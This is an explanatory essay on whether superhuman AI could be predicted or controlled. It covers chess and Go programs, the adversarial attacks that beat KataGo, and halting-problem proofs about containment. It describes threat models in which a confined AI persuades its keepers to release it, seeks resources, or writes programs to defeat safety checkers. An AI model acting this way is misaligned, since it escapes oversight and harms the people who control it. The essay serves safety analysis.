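# Could superhuman AI be predicted or controlled? The houseplant comparison and the case for handling AI experiments like dangerous biology

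## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and writers argue that people could neither foresee what such a machine would do nor keep it in check, and that people would stand to it roughly as a houseplant stands to its owner. They conclude that experiments which might produce one call for the caution that governments and laboratories apply to dangerous biology. In numbered form the argument is this:

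1. A machine far more intelligent than people would act in ways that people could not predict.
2. People cannot reliably control what they cannot predict.
3. A failure of control could spread beyond the laboratory, and might be impossible to reverse.
4. Therefore experiments that might produce such a machine call for the caution that people give to dangerous organisms or to biological weapons.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) combines the first two premises in one question: "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" An opinion piece in Scientific American makes the same inference, relying on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He held that people cannot explain or predict today's systems and so have no hope of controlling much smarter ones. Whether this conclusion follows depends heavily on what "intelligent",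 "predict" and "control" mean.

### What "far more intelligent" means

A chess program that beats every human player is superhuman only at chess, while a superintelligence would surpass humans across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre reserves "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new skills, and he uses "superintelligence" for anything more capable. He notes that no single person meets even the AGI standard, which is closer to what a large group of leading experts could do together.

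The writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single dimension. If he is right, premise 1 has no subject. Aguirre accepts half of this argument, that intelligence has many dimensions, and says an AI system will be far ahead of people on some while it lags on others. But a definition based on tasks does not need a single scale. If a machine scores higher than the best humans on every task, it comes out ahead however one weights the tasks. If it scores higher on nearly every task, it comes out ahead unless nearly all the weight falls on the exceptions. Kelly's objection is stronger for today's uneven systems, because whether they are smarter than us does depend on the weights.

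### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

Premise 1 has a short proof. If a weaker player could always foresee the move a stronger player would make, the weaker player could make those moves and play just as well, so it would not be weaker. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) quotes Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, making the same point about an AI system that designs its own successors: if it could predict them in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

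The proof is sound but narrow. It shows that prediction must fail in some cases, but not how often. It also concerns only a system's actions, the particular steps it takes, and people can often foresee an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), by the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is built on this difference. When Yudkowsky called the chess champion Garry Kasparov a brilliant player, he could not guess Kasparov's moves, but he expected him to win.

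A reader on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a page that reopened discussion of the essay, objected that coins behave in the same way. Nobody can predict each toss, yet the number of heads in 1,000 fair tosses will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. The reader is right that unpredictable steps with a predictable result are not a mark of intelligence, since a coin has none. But the forecast about Kasparov comes from knowing what he is trying to do, rather than from averaging as with the coin. It holds up even when a capable opponent works to prevent the result.

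So predicting outcomes depends on knowing goals. In chess the goal is fixed in advance, but even the makers of a general-purpose system may be uncertain of its goals. Knowing the goal is also not enough to predict the steps the system will take to reach it, and those steps may cause the damage. A 2023 Nautilus essay on the control problem stressed this point about steps.

Aguirre distinguishes a system's results (its actual outputs) from its scope (the areas in which it operates) and its behaviour (the sorts of things it does). Nobody can predict the moves of a top chess program, but it will do nothing except play chess. A general-purpose system can surprise people in all three respects. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model developed abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre considers this kind of surprise the most important for safety, ahead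 of the randomness in a system's outputs and the general difficulty of working out what a program will do without running it. The proof about stronger players does not cover this kind of surprise, and his evidence for it is what happened with GPT-4 and similar models.

Another reply to premise 1 came up in an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). People often say that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to insects. Hal Finney, a software developer, answered that insects predict humans rather well at the level of detail that matters to them. A butterfly flees large animals, and its crude model of people is correct because some of those animals would catch it. Humans might likewise predict a few simple facts about a mind they could never understand. That seems right, but such a model leaves out a great deal, as a butterfly's model of people leaves out insecticide.

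### Control and alignment

In this discussion, control is people's ability to understand, direct, limit, correct and stop a system. Alignment is the degree to which the system's goals match what its makers or users intend. Either can exist without the other. A dog that wants to chase sheep but is held on a short lead is under control without being aligned. An airline pilot and a passenger both want a safe landing, but the passenger cannot direct, correct or stop the pilot.

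Premise 2 looks weaker once we break control down in this way. An electrician who fits a fuse does not need to know which appliance will fail, or when. Similarly, limits and off-switches can work without anyone predicting the system's particular actions, as long as the system does not act against them. Defenders of premise 2 challenge that condition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would have ample time to devise "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge also doubted that building rules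 into the machine would work. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and that competition would favour less restricted versions.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied directly to premise 2, in an argument that Asterisk magazine discussed in a 2023 guide to AI safety research. He argued that if a system optimises the objectives people give it while it runs, they can control it through outcomes, whatever steps it chooses. The guide concluded that neither his proposal nor any other existing one could guarantee this control, and it quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saying the same. LeCun's idea could still work in practice without a guarantee, and a fair number of researchers at the large laboratories expected existing methods to be roughly good enough.

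Alignment matters to the argument because losing control of a machine would be much less alarming if its goals matched people's, but it is hard to know whether they do. Aguirre divides the task into working out what people want, building systems that regularly act on it, and building systems that care about it rather than only acting as if they do. Outside observation can test how a system regularly behaves, but it is a poor guide to whether the system cares. He adds that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, including the concentration of power in whoever owned an obedient superintelligence.

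### Whether a failure could spread or be final

The first half of premise 3 is fairly easy to accept, because people can copy software together with everything it has learned. This is one reason writers compare AI to biology, where the hazard also multiplies, rather than to, say, chemical factories.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether humanity gets only one attempt. According to Asterisk, Yudkowsky and those who share his outlook believe that it does. They think that a system past some threshold would quickly amplify its own intelligence, and that its makers would notice their mistakes only once it was vastly superhuman. Researchers around Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, expected more gradual progress. Tools that work on current systems might then work on later ones, and people could correct failures while they were still small. This view challenges premise 3,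 but the same researchers also thought that AI systems could take power without being smarter than people, if there were enough of them and the economy depended on them. In that case, premise 3 could hold even if premise 1 does not.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher whom Nautilus quoted in 2015, argued that the disaster scenarios made no sense because a machine unstable enough to behave so badly would be too unstable to become dangerously intelligent. This assumes that a competent machine would also have sensible goals. Soares had argued in the same article that a machine might understand moral behaviour perfectly well and have no preference for it, and such a machine need not be unstable.

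*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a milder reply. It argues that an intelligent system would have many ways to benefit from cooperating with people and would explore those before it settled on hostility. The post concedes that some of these arrangements would resemble domestication, with the machine in effect farming people. This would count against extinction, but people would still not control the machine.

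### Two models of caution from biology

Writers who compare AI with dangerous biology often run together two regimes that work quite differently.

Biosafety is the set of rules and equipment that prevents accidents in permitted research by controlling how experiments are done. Under American guidelines that grew out of a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, scientists who want to clone potentially lethal DNA combinations must register the work and get a safety committee's approval, according to Nautilus. More dangerous organisms require stricter precautions.

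A prohibition removes that question. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, no airlock or safety committee makes it lawful to develop one. (A moratorium is a temporary halt that lasts until agreed conditions are met, so it can end in either regime.)

Premises 1 to 3 do not settle which of these should apply. Biosafety assumes that containment works, meaning that people can keep a hazard inside a set boundary even when they cannot predict everything it does there. If unpredictability makes containment impossible too, as Vinge believed, better laboratory practice is not enough and the argument supports only a halt or a ban. If containment can work, the same premises support letting experiments continue under graded precautions. Aguirre wants both approaches, with hard caps on the computing power that goes into AI, to prevent the most capable systems from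 being built, and tiered regulation for systems below the caps. Vinge expected bans to fail as well. He wrote that the economic and military advantages of each advance were so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This objection applies to the argument's conclusion and does not affect the three premises.

In this comparison, AI itself is the hazard. The model corresponds to the organism, and the developer's computers to the sealed laboratory. The risk that AI might help someone make a pathogen is a separate problem. In that case the danger comes from the person and the pathogen, and it could arise even if the AI were entirely predictable and did exactly what its user asked.

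### Turing, Good and Vinge

The worry is about as old as computing. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to a 1951 text by the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think. Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, sketched a mechanism by which machine intelligence could keep increasing in 1959 and set it out in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first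 such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, which is not the conclusion later writers drew from his mechanism. He expected to be able to explain the first machine in part, but said he was in no position to guess the principles of the later ones, which machines would design.

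In 1993, Vinge turned that modest aside into his central claim. He wrote that once superhuman intelligence arrives, "our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His claim is broader than premise 1 because it covers all of history after such machines arrive. He later weakened it, saying in the 1998 email debate only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He was happy to speculate about what would follow, though he joked that he had no business doing so. The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to get him to be more specific, complained that by then the idea seemed to mean little more than that superhuman machines would bring big changes.

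### Capabilities and forecasts in late 2026

In 2015 Loosemore could reasonably compare AI research to the age of inventors tinkering with flapping-wing aircraft, but that comparison is now out of date. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% on a test that humans solve completely, and 99.9% when it ran with OpenAI's own context-management features. The best score when the test was released in March was about 0.5%. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) claimed that the company had a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. None of this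 amounts to superintelligence, and forecasters disagree by decades about when even the stage before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive. In July 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) found a median expert date of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100. Predicting a date for superintelligence also requires guessing how long the step from AGI would take, and those guesses range from overnight to many years.

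## Chess and Go programs: what can be foreseen about a stronger player

Board games are a good test of premise 1 because programs have played chess and Go far better than people for years, and nobody doubts that those programs are built to win. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, applies the short proof of premise 1 to Deep Blue and concludes that its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves in order to build a superhuman player.

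The article is named after Vernor Vinge, but its claim is milder than his. Under Vingean uncertainty, a person facing a very capable mind becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final result. The article explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about a mind smarter than their own.

### How prediction and skill are connected

To separate these two kinds of confidence, the article describes a hypothetical second machine, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down how likely each legal move seems. Even a beginner can do this without being overconfident, by giving each of twenty legal moves 5% if they have no idea which is best. RandomBlue then picks its own move at random, using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator therefore has the same expectations of both machines on any single turn, but still expects Deep Blue to play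 brilliantly over a whole game and RandomBlue to play badly, because RandomBlue's moves are only as good as the spectator's guesses.

When Deep Blue makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something the spectator missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a poor one chosen at random. Yudkowsky wrote in *Expected Creative Surprises*, an October 2008 post, that the more a superior player's moves surprised him, the more confident he became that he would lose. A reader replied that an opponent who moves completely at random is also surprising, but that each of those surprises makes one more confident of winning. The reader was right that surprise alone isn't a sign of a superior mind, so the spectator has to know already that the opponent is strong and wants to win before taking a surprising move as a good one.

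In Yudkowsky's version of the thought experiment, the lottery used his own guesses about Kasparov's moves, and he expected it to play much worse than Kasparov. Another reader suggested asking Kasparov for the percentages instead, which would produce a formidable player, though it might still lose to Kasparov because a lottery sometimes picks a weak move. Better forecasts make a better player, so the proof has a graded form as well as an all-or-nothing one.

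The graded form of Premise 1 still allows a lot of partial prediction. Many chess moves are forced or obvious, such as recapturing a piece, and a weaker player can foresee those. Suppose a spectator can predict 90% of a champion's moves, with the misses scattered at random. In a 40-move game, the spectator would miss four moves on average and would predict every move correctly only about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015). If the spectator played the predicted moves against a strong opponent, any of those four errors could lose the game. Similarly, people might foresee nearly everything a superintelligence did and still miss the few actions that mattered most. Premise 1 is secure in this weaker form, but it does not support the claim that a superintelligence would be completely unpredictable.

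The proof does not apply in some domains. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn the best move in every position, so no player, however intelligent, can be unpredictably better. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for such simple, closed domains. A developer could use this exception by limiting a machine to a few actions whose consequences people have already worked out, but the machine would then be much less useful.

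### Predicting a program by running a copy

Someone who knows nothing about chess can predict a chess program perfectly by running a second copy with the same settings and random numbers, giving it the same position, and reading off its move. This does not refute the proof, since that person could also play as well as the program by copying its moves. But all the skill is in the copy, and using it does not make the person any smarter.

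This matters for control, because the developers of an AI system can run as many copies of it as they can afford. However, a copy needs the same inputs as the original. In chess those are little more than the position on the board, but an agent on the internet responds to what other people and computers do, which its developers cannot fully supply in advance. Running a copy also shows what the system will do in one situation but not why, so it is a poor guide to the next situation. A result in the theory of computation shows that no method can answer such questions for every possible program. And if the system is dangerous, running a copy to find out what it will do is a dangerous experiment unless containment works.

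### Why the result stays predictable

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, A's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. Suppose A is 750 points stronger. The exponent is then −750/400 = −1.875, and 10^−1.875 is about 0.0133, so E is 1/1.0133, or about 0.987. Over a hundred games, A should collect between 98 and 99 points. Someone who did not know the rules of chess could make this forecast, which contains no information about any move that A will play. Researchers can use the formula for other contests too, including those between an AI system and its overseer, provided that the players can be ranked in a single order of strength: if A usually beats B and B usually beats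 C, then A must usually beat C.

The best-known case of an unforeseen move toward a known goal comes from the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. On move 37 AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. Its developers later reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one. Hardly anyone could have predicted the move, but everyone knew its purpose was to win. The result was harder to predict than it looks in hindsight, because that required knowing how strong AlphaGo was, and even Lee had expected to beat it easily.

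In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains such forecasts with the example of a drive to the airport. A visitor being driven through an unfamiliar city by a local friend cannot predict each turn, but can be confident that they will reach the airport. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took a different route. A reader replied that this kind of prediction is not peculiar to intelligence. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, one can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Both the driver and the thermostat select actions to bring about a result, and adjust them as circumstances change.

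A forecaster needs to know a system's goal and have some reason to think the system can reach it. For a chess program, thousands of past games are evidence of its skill. A general-purpose AI system's record covers only the kinds of situation it has already encountered. Its goals are also uncertain, because its developers train it by adjusting it toward outputs they prefer and then have to infer from its behaviour what goals it has acquired, if it has any stable ones.

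People may be able to predict something about a machine even without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer who found it could work out that it gathered and distributed energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. This inference relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. The idea makes machines with unknown goals somewhat more predictable, but unfortunately it implies that they would try to acquire energy and other resources, which people also need.

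Another approach is to reason about a system's design. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, considers a machine that builds a smarter successor. It starts from Soares's remark about smarter successors that Nautilus quoted. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference Arbital, whoever approves the successor's design must do so without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do. The designer cannot check a list of future actions and has to rely on general statements, such as "whatever it does, it will first have proved that the action is safe". Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that reason about their successors through formal proofs of this sort, though they thought it unlikely that real systems would rely on proofs alone. Deep Blue's programmers had similar but less formal knowledge. They could not foresee its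 moves, but they knew from the way it searched through possible continuations that its moves would be aimed at winning.

### The hidden weakness in KataGo

Go programs were also expected to play reliably for a theoretical reason. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself, and mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of this process lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how exploitable the real program was. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

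Researchers trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo and used the copy's neural network to predict KataGo's likely replies, so it was predicting a stronger player by running a copy of it. It learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. They trained a new attacker, which found a different method: it drew KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the group.

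The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting the researchers estimated to be much stronger than the best human players. Searching further ahead helped KataGo only to a degree. When KataGo used ten million steps of search per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it.

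No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the Elo formula always favours the player with the higher rating. The attacker would have to be rated above KataGo (by about 620 points, to give a score of 97.3%), KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker. A forecast such as 0.987 is therefore reliable only while the opponent plays more or less like the opponents whose games produced the ratings.

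KataGo's own forecasts also failed. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. In this case a stronger player could not foresee a weaker one's plan. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows that a system that is less capable overall can still be hard to predict because it searches among options that others have difficulty handling.

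People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, playing unaided, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method to beat several other leading Go programs.

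KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a powerful system through its outcomes alone. People knew KataGo's goal exactly and its record was superb, yet the forecast that it would beat a player of amateur strength was badly wrong. A general-purpose system could have similar weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Wang and colleagues mention that such a failure could have dire consequences in financial trading or self-driving vehicles.

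A program that a well-prepared human can beat may still be superhuman, depending on whether the word describes average or worst-case results. KataGo plays far better than any human in ordinary games but worse than a careful novice in one unusual type of position. A machine could likewise meet a definition of superintelligence based on performance on nearly all tasks and still fail in ways that a person would not.

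### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of its practice games started from positions like those in the attack. The existing attacker gradually stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had kept adding positions to its practice games, but a new attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games. The researchers also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and the last attacker beat the last defender in 42% of games. Finally, they suspected that the type of neural network might be the problem, so they built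 a professional-strength Go program on a different type, called a vision transformer. Its attacker won 78% of games. In all these games, the defending program searched about 65,000 steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay the best humans.

Most of the successful attacks were versions of the same ring-shaped trap. The versions differ only slightly to a human player, and people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid them. The programs had trained on many examples but did not generalize from one version to the next. This suggests that what KataGo had learned about these groups of stones was quite unlike the simple idea a person learns, even though it otherwise played much better than people do.

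The defences made successful attacks harder, and protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. The difficulty in their nine-round experiment was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. However, they expect the problem to be harder outside Go, which is a small, self-contained domain with exact rules.

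The same results offer some encouragement to people who hope to control stronger systems, since they show that a weaker party can sometimes win. But KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from its defeats, and the attacker could lose as many practice games as it liked without consequence. AI developers have similar advantages over a model that they are still testing on their own computers, but they would lose them if the system could learn from their attempts or had already begun to act in the outside world. One defence that Tseng and colleagues propose for future work is to let the Go program update itself while an attacker is still learning to beat it, so that the attacker no longer faces a frozen opponent.

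### Learning the stronger player's ideas

People can try to learn what a stronger player knows instead of looking for its weaknesses. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in 2025.

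The researchers studied the numbers inside AlphaZero's network as it evaluated positions, using a mathematical optimisation method to find directions in those numbers that corresponded to chess concepts. Many of these concepts would be useless to a human player because people already knew them or could not learn them. The researchers therefore kept only those that looked new compared with human games and that another program could learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they collected positions in which it strongly affected AlphaZero's choice of move.

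In the human trial, four top grandmasters first tried to solve a set of these positions on their own, then saw AlphaZero's chosen moves, and finally worked on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge beyond what people have, but that people can grasp at least some of it.

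This fits the graded form of the proof. As the grandmasters learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves, they became better at predicting the program, which was the same as becoming better at playing those positions. It also shows that a gap in skill need not be permanent, since someone who cannot foresee a stronger player's moves today may foresee more of them after studying how it evaluates positions. That would help with control even if people never caught up completely, because they could recognise some of the reasons behind a surprising action.

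The evidence is thin, however. There were only four players, and all went through the same stages, so it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or just got used to this kind of puzzle. The researchers also chose positions to bring out one concept at a time, and a player who improves on them may not foresee AlphaZero's moves any better in a full game. The participants were among the best chess players in the world, so the result is little guide to how much a less expert person could learn. Most importantly, the method discarded concepts that failed a test of teachability, so the trial cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would remain out of reach for people however long they studied it.

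## The proof that no program can check every other program for harm

People who can't predict everything a machine will do might settle for knowing that it will never harm anyone. A second program, fast enough to keep up with the machine, could check each program for harm before it runs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no such checker can be right about every program. The Max Planck Society headlined its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which claims a good deal more than the paper proved.

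### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or "halt", and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, while one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 never does. For many programs, it isn't obvious whether they will halt. Running a program may not tell us, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program will halt for every program and every input.

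The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is a procedure, Halt, that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether the program would halt on that input. We can then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program as input and uses Halt to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. If Halt returns yes, Contrary loops forever, and if Halt returns no, Contrary stops.

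Suppose Contrary is given its own text as input. If Halt reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Halt reports that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong in both cases, so Halt cannot exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the question of harm to the question of halting:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
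2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out one specified harmful act.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful act only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. If Harm reports "harmful", T halts on I. If it reports "harmless", T runs forever.
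5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm. It holds even if the inspector can read the whole program, take as long as it needs, and use a perfect definition of harm.

These five steps don't require T to be intelligent. It could be a program that sorts a list of names, so the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, and point out that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about a machine that learns, but this doubt is separate from the theorem. The theorem covers programs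 in general and holds whether or not such machines ever arrive, though Manuel Alfonseca told the reporter Yuan (2021) that it will be "just a theoretical exercise" if not even artificial general intelligence arrives.

### What follows from the theorem

Every checker gets at least one program wrong or never finishes checking it, but this does not mean that any particular program is impossible to check. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this objection soon after the paper appeared, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER's response traces the core of the paper's argument to the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, who proved in 1953 that if a question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The response compares this to mathematics, where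 no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise formally verified particular programs, some as large as an operating system.

Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle called the busy beaver to suggest that individual cases can be very hard too. The busy beaver is the program of a given size, written for a very simple computer, that writes the most symbols before it halts. Identifying it requires knowing which other programs of that size never halt. When they published, the record for five-state programs belonged to one that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, has since settled these cases and confirmed the record in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method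 exists for deciding whether a program halts. But six-state programs are far harder, and all of these programs are tiny compared with an AI system.

Even a particular program's safety may be impossible to prove. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to this problem. Whatever consistent system of proof a checker uses, it will be unable to prove that some safe programs are safe. A developer who is free to choose the design can avoid such programs, but one who has already built a system may find that its safety cannot be proved.

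Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that a particular program might still be checkable. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Checking it on all possible inputs would then be as hard as checking all programs. CSER answers that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. CSER also points out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but we don't call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

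The proof requires a system that can run any program and whose output can trigger harm. A laptop can run any program, but if it isn't connected to anything dangerous, a program on it cannot do much damage. A later paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argues from Gödel and Turing that any powerful enough AI model will be unpredictable. For the same reason, that claim goes further than their theorems support. Keeping a system disconnected from anything dangerous is a weaker defence if the system talks to people, because it is hard to say in advance which sentences could cause harm.

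*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, described containment in its abstract as impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract narrowed the claim to "total containment", and a new passage says approximate methods might reduce the checker's error rate to an arbitrarily small positive number. This is hard to reconcile with the comment by Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, in the Max Planck Society release that the result makes "the containment algorithm unusable", since engineers use many methods with a small error rate.

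### Finite memory and time limits

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states. If it has not halted after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. An inspector can therefore determine whether the program halts by running it for 2^m steps.

With 80 bits of memory, this would take about two weeks on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second. Each additional bit doubles the time, so the method is hopeless at a million bits (an eighth of a megabyte). Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no shortcut works for every program. A checker that is always right must take roughly as many steps as the slowest programs it judges and have more memory than they do.

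A time limit helps in the same way and has the same drawback. An inspector can run a program in isolation for an hour to find out whether it does anything forbidden in that time. No checker can always be right and always faster, because someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker reports. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of eight checkers and tried eight time limits. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that watched the program for half the time.

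Programs like these are rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden act. A checker that examined only the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but one that examined 128 steps missed none. A low error rate on random programs therefore gives little assurance against a superintelligence that writes programs to get past the checker.

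### A checker that refuses when in doubt

The theorem concerns checkers that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A checker can avoid approving anything harmful by refusing whatever it cannot prove harmless. Suppose the only forbidden act is opening a certain safe. The checker first checks whether every loop in the program runs a fixed number of times. If so, the program must finish, so the checker runs it to the end with the safe disconnected and approves it if it never tries to open the safe. It refuses all other programs.

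| Program | Checker's answer | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| For each even number from 4 to 1,000, open the safe if the number is not the sum of two primes. Then stop. | Approved | Yes. All 499 numbers pass. |
| Start at 1 and keep adding 1. Open the safe if the total ever reaches 0. | Refused | Yes. A total that only grows cannot return to 0. |
| For each even number from 4 upwards, without end, open the safe if the number is not the sum of two primes. | Refused | Nobody knows. |

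The last program, Pérez-Acle's example, is safe only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved or refuted, though it has no exceptions below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps and it did no harm, but no test of this kind can prove it safe.

The programmer could add a rule to the checker about totals that only grow, and it would then approve the second program. More rules would let it approve more programs, but there would always be harmless ones it couldn't approve. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that searches for proof that the checker approves it and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore harmless. Such a program exists for every sound checker and is not much longer than the checker itself. The argument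 uses the same trick as Turing's proof, but here the checker fails to approve a harmless program instead of approving a dangerous one.

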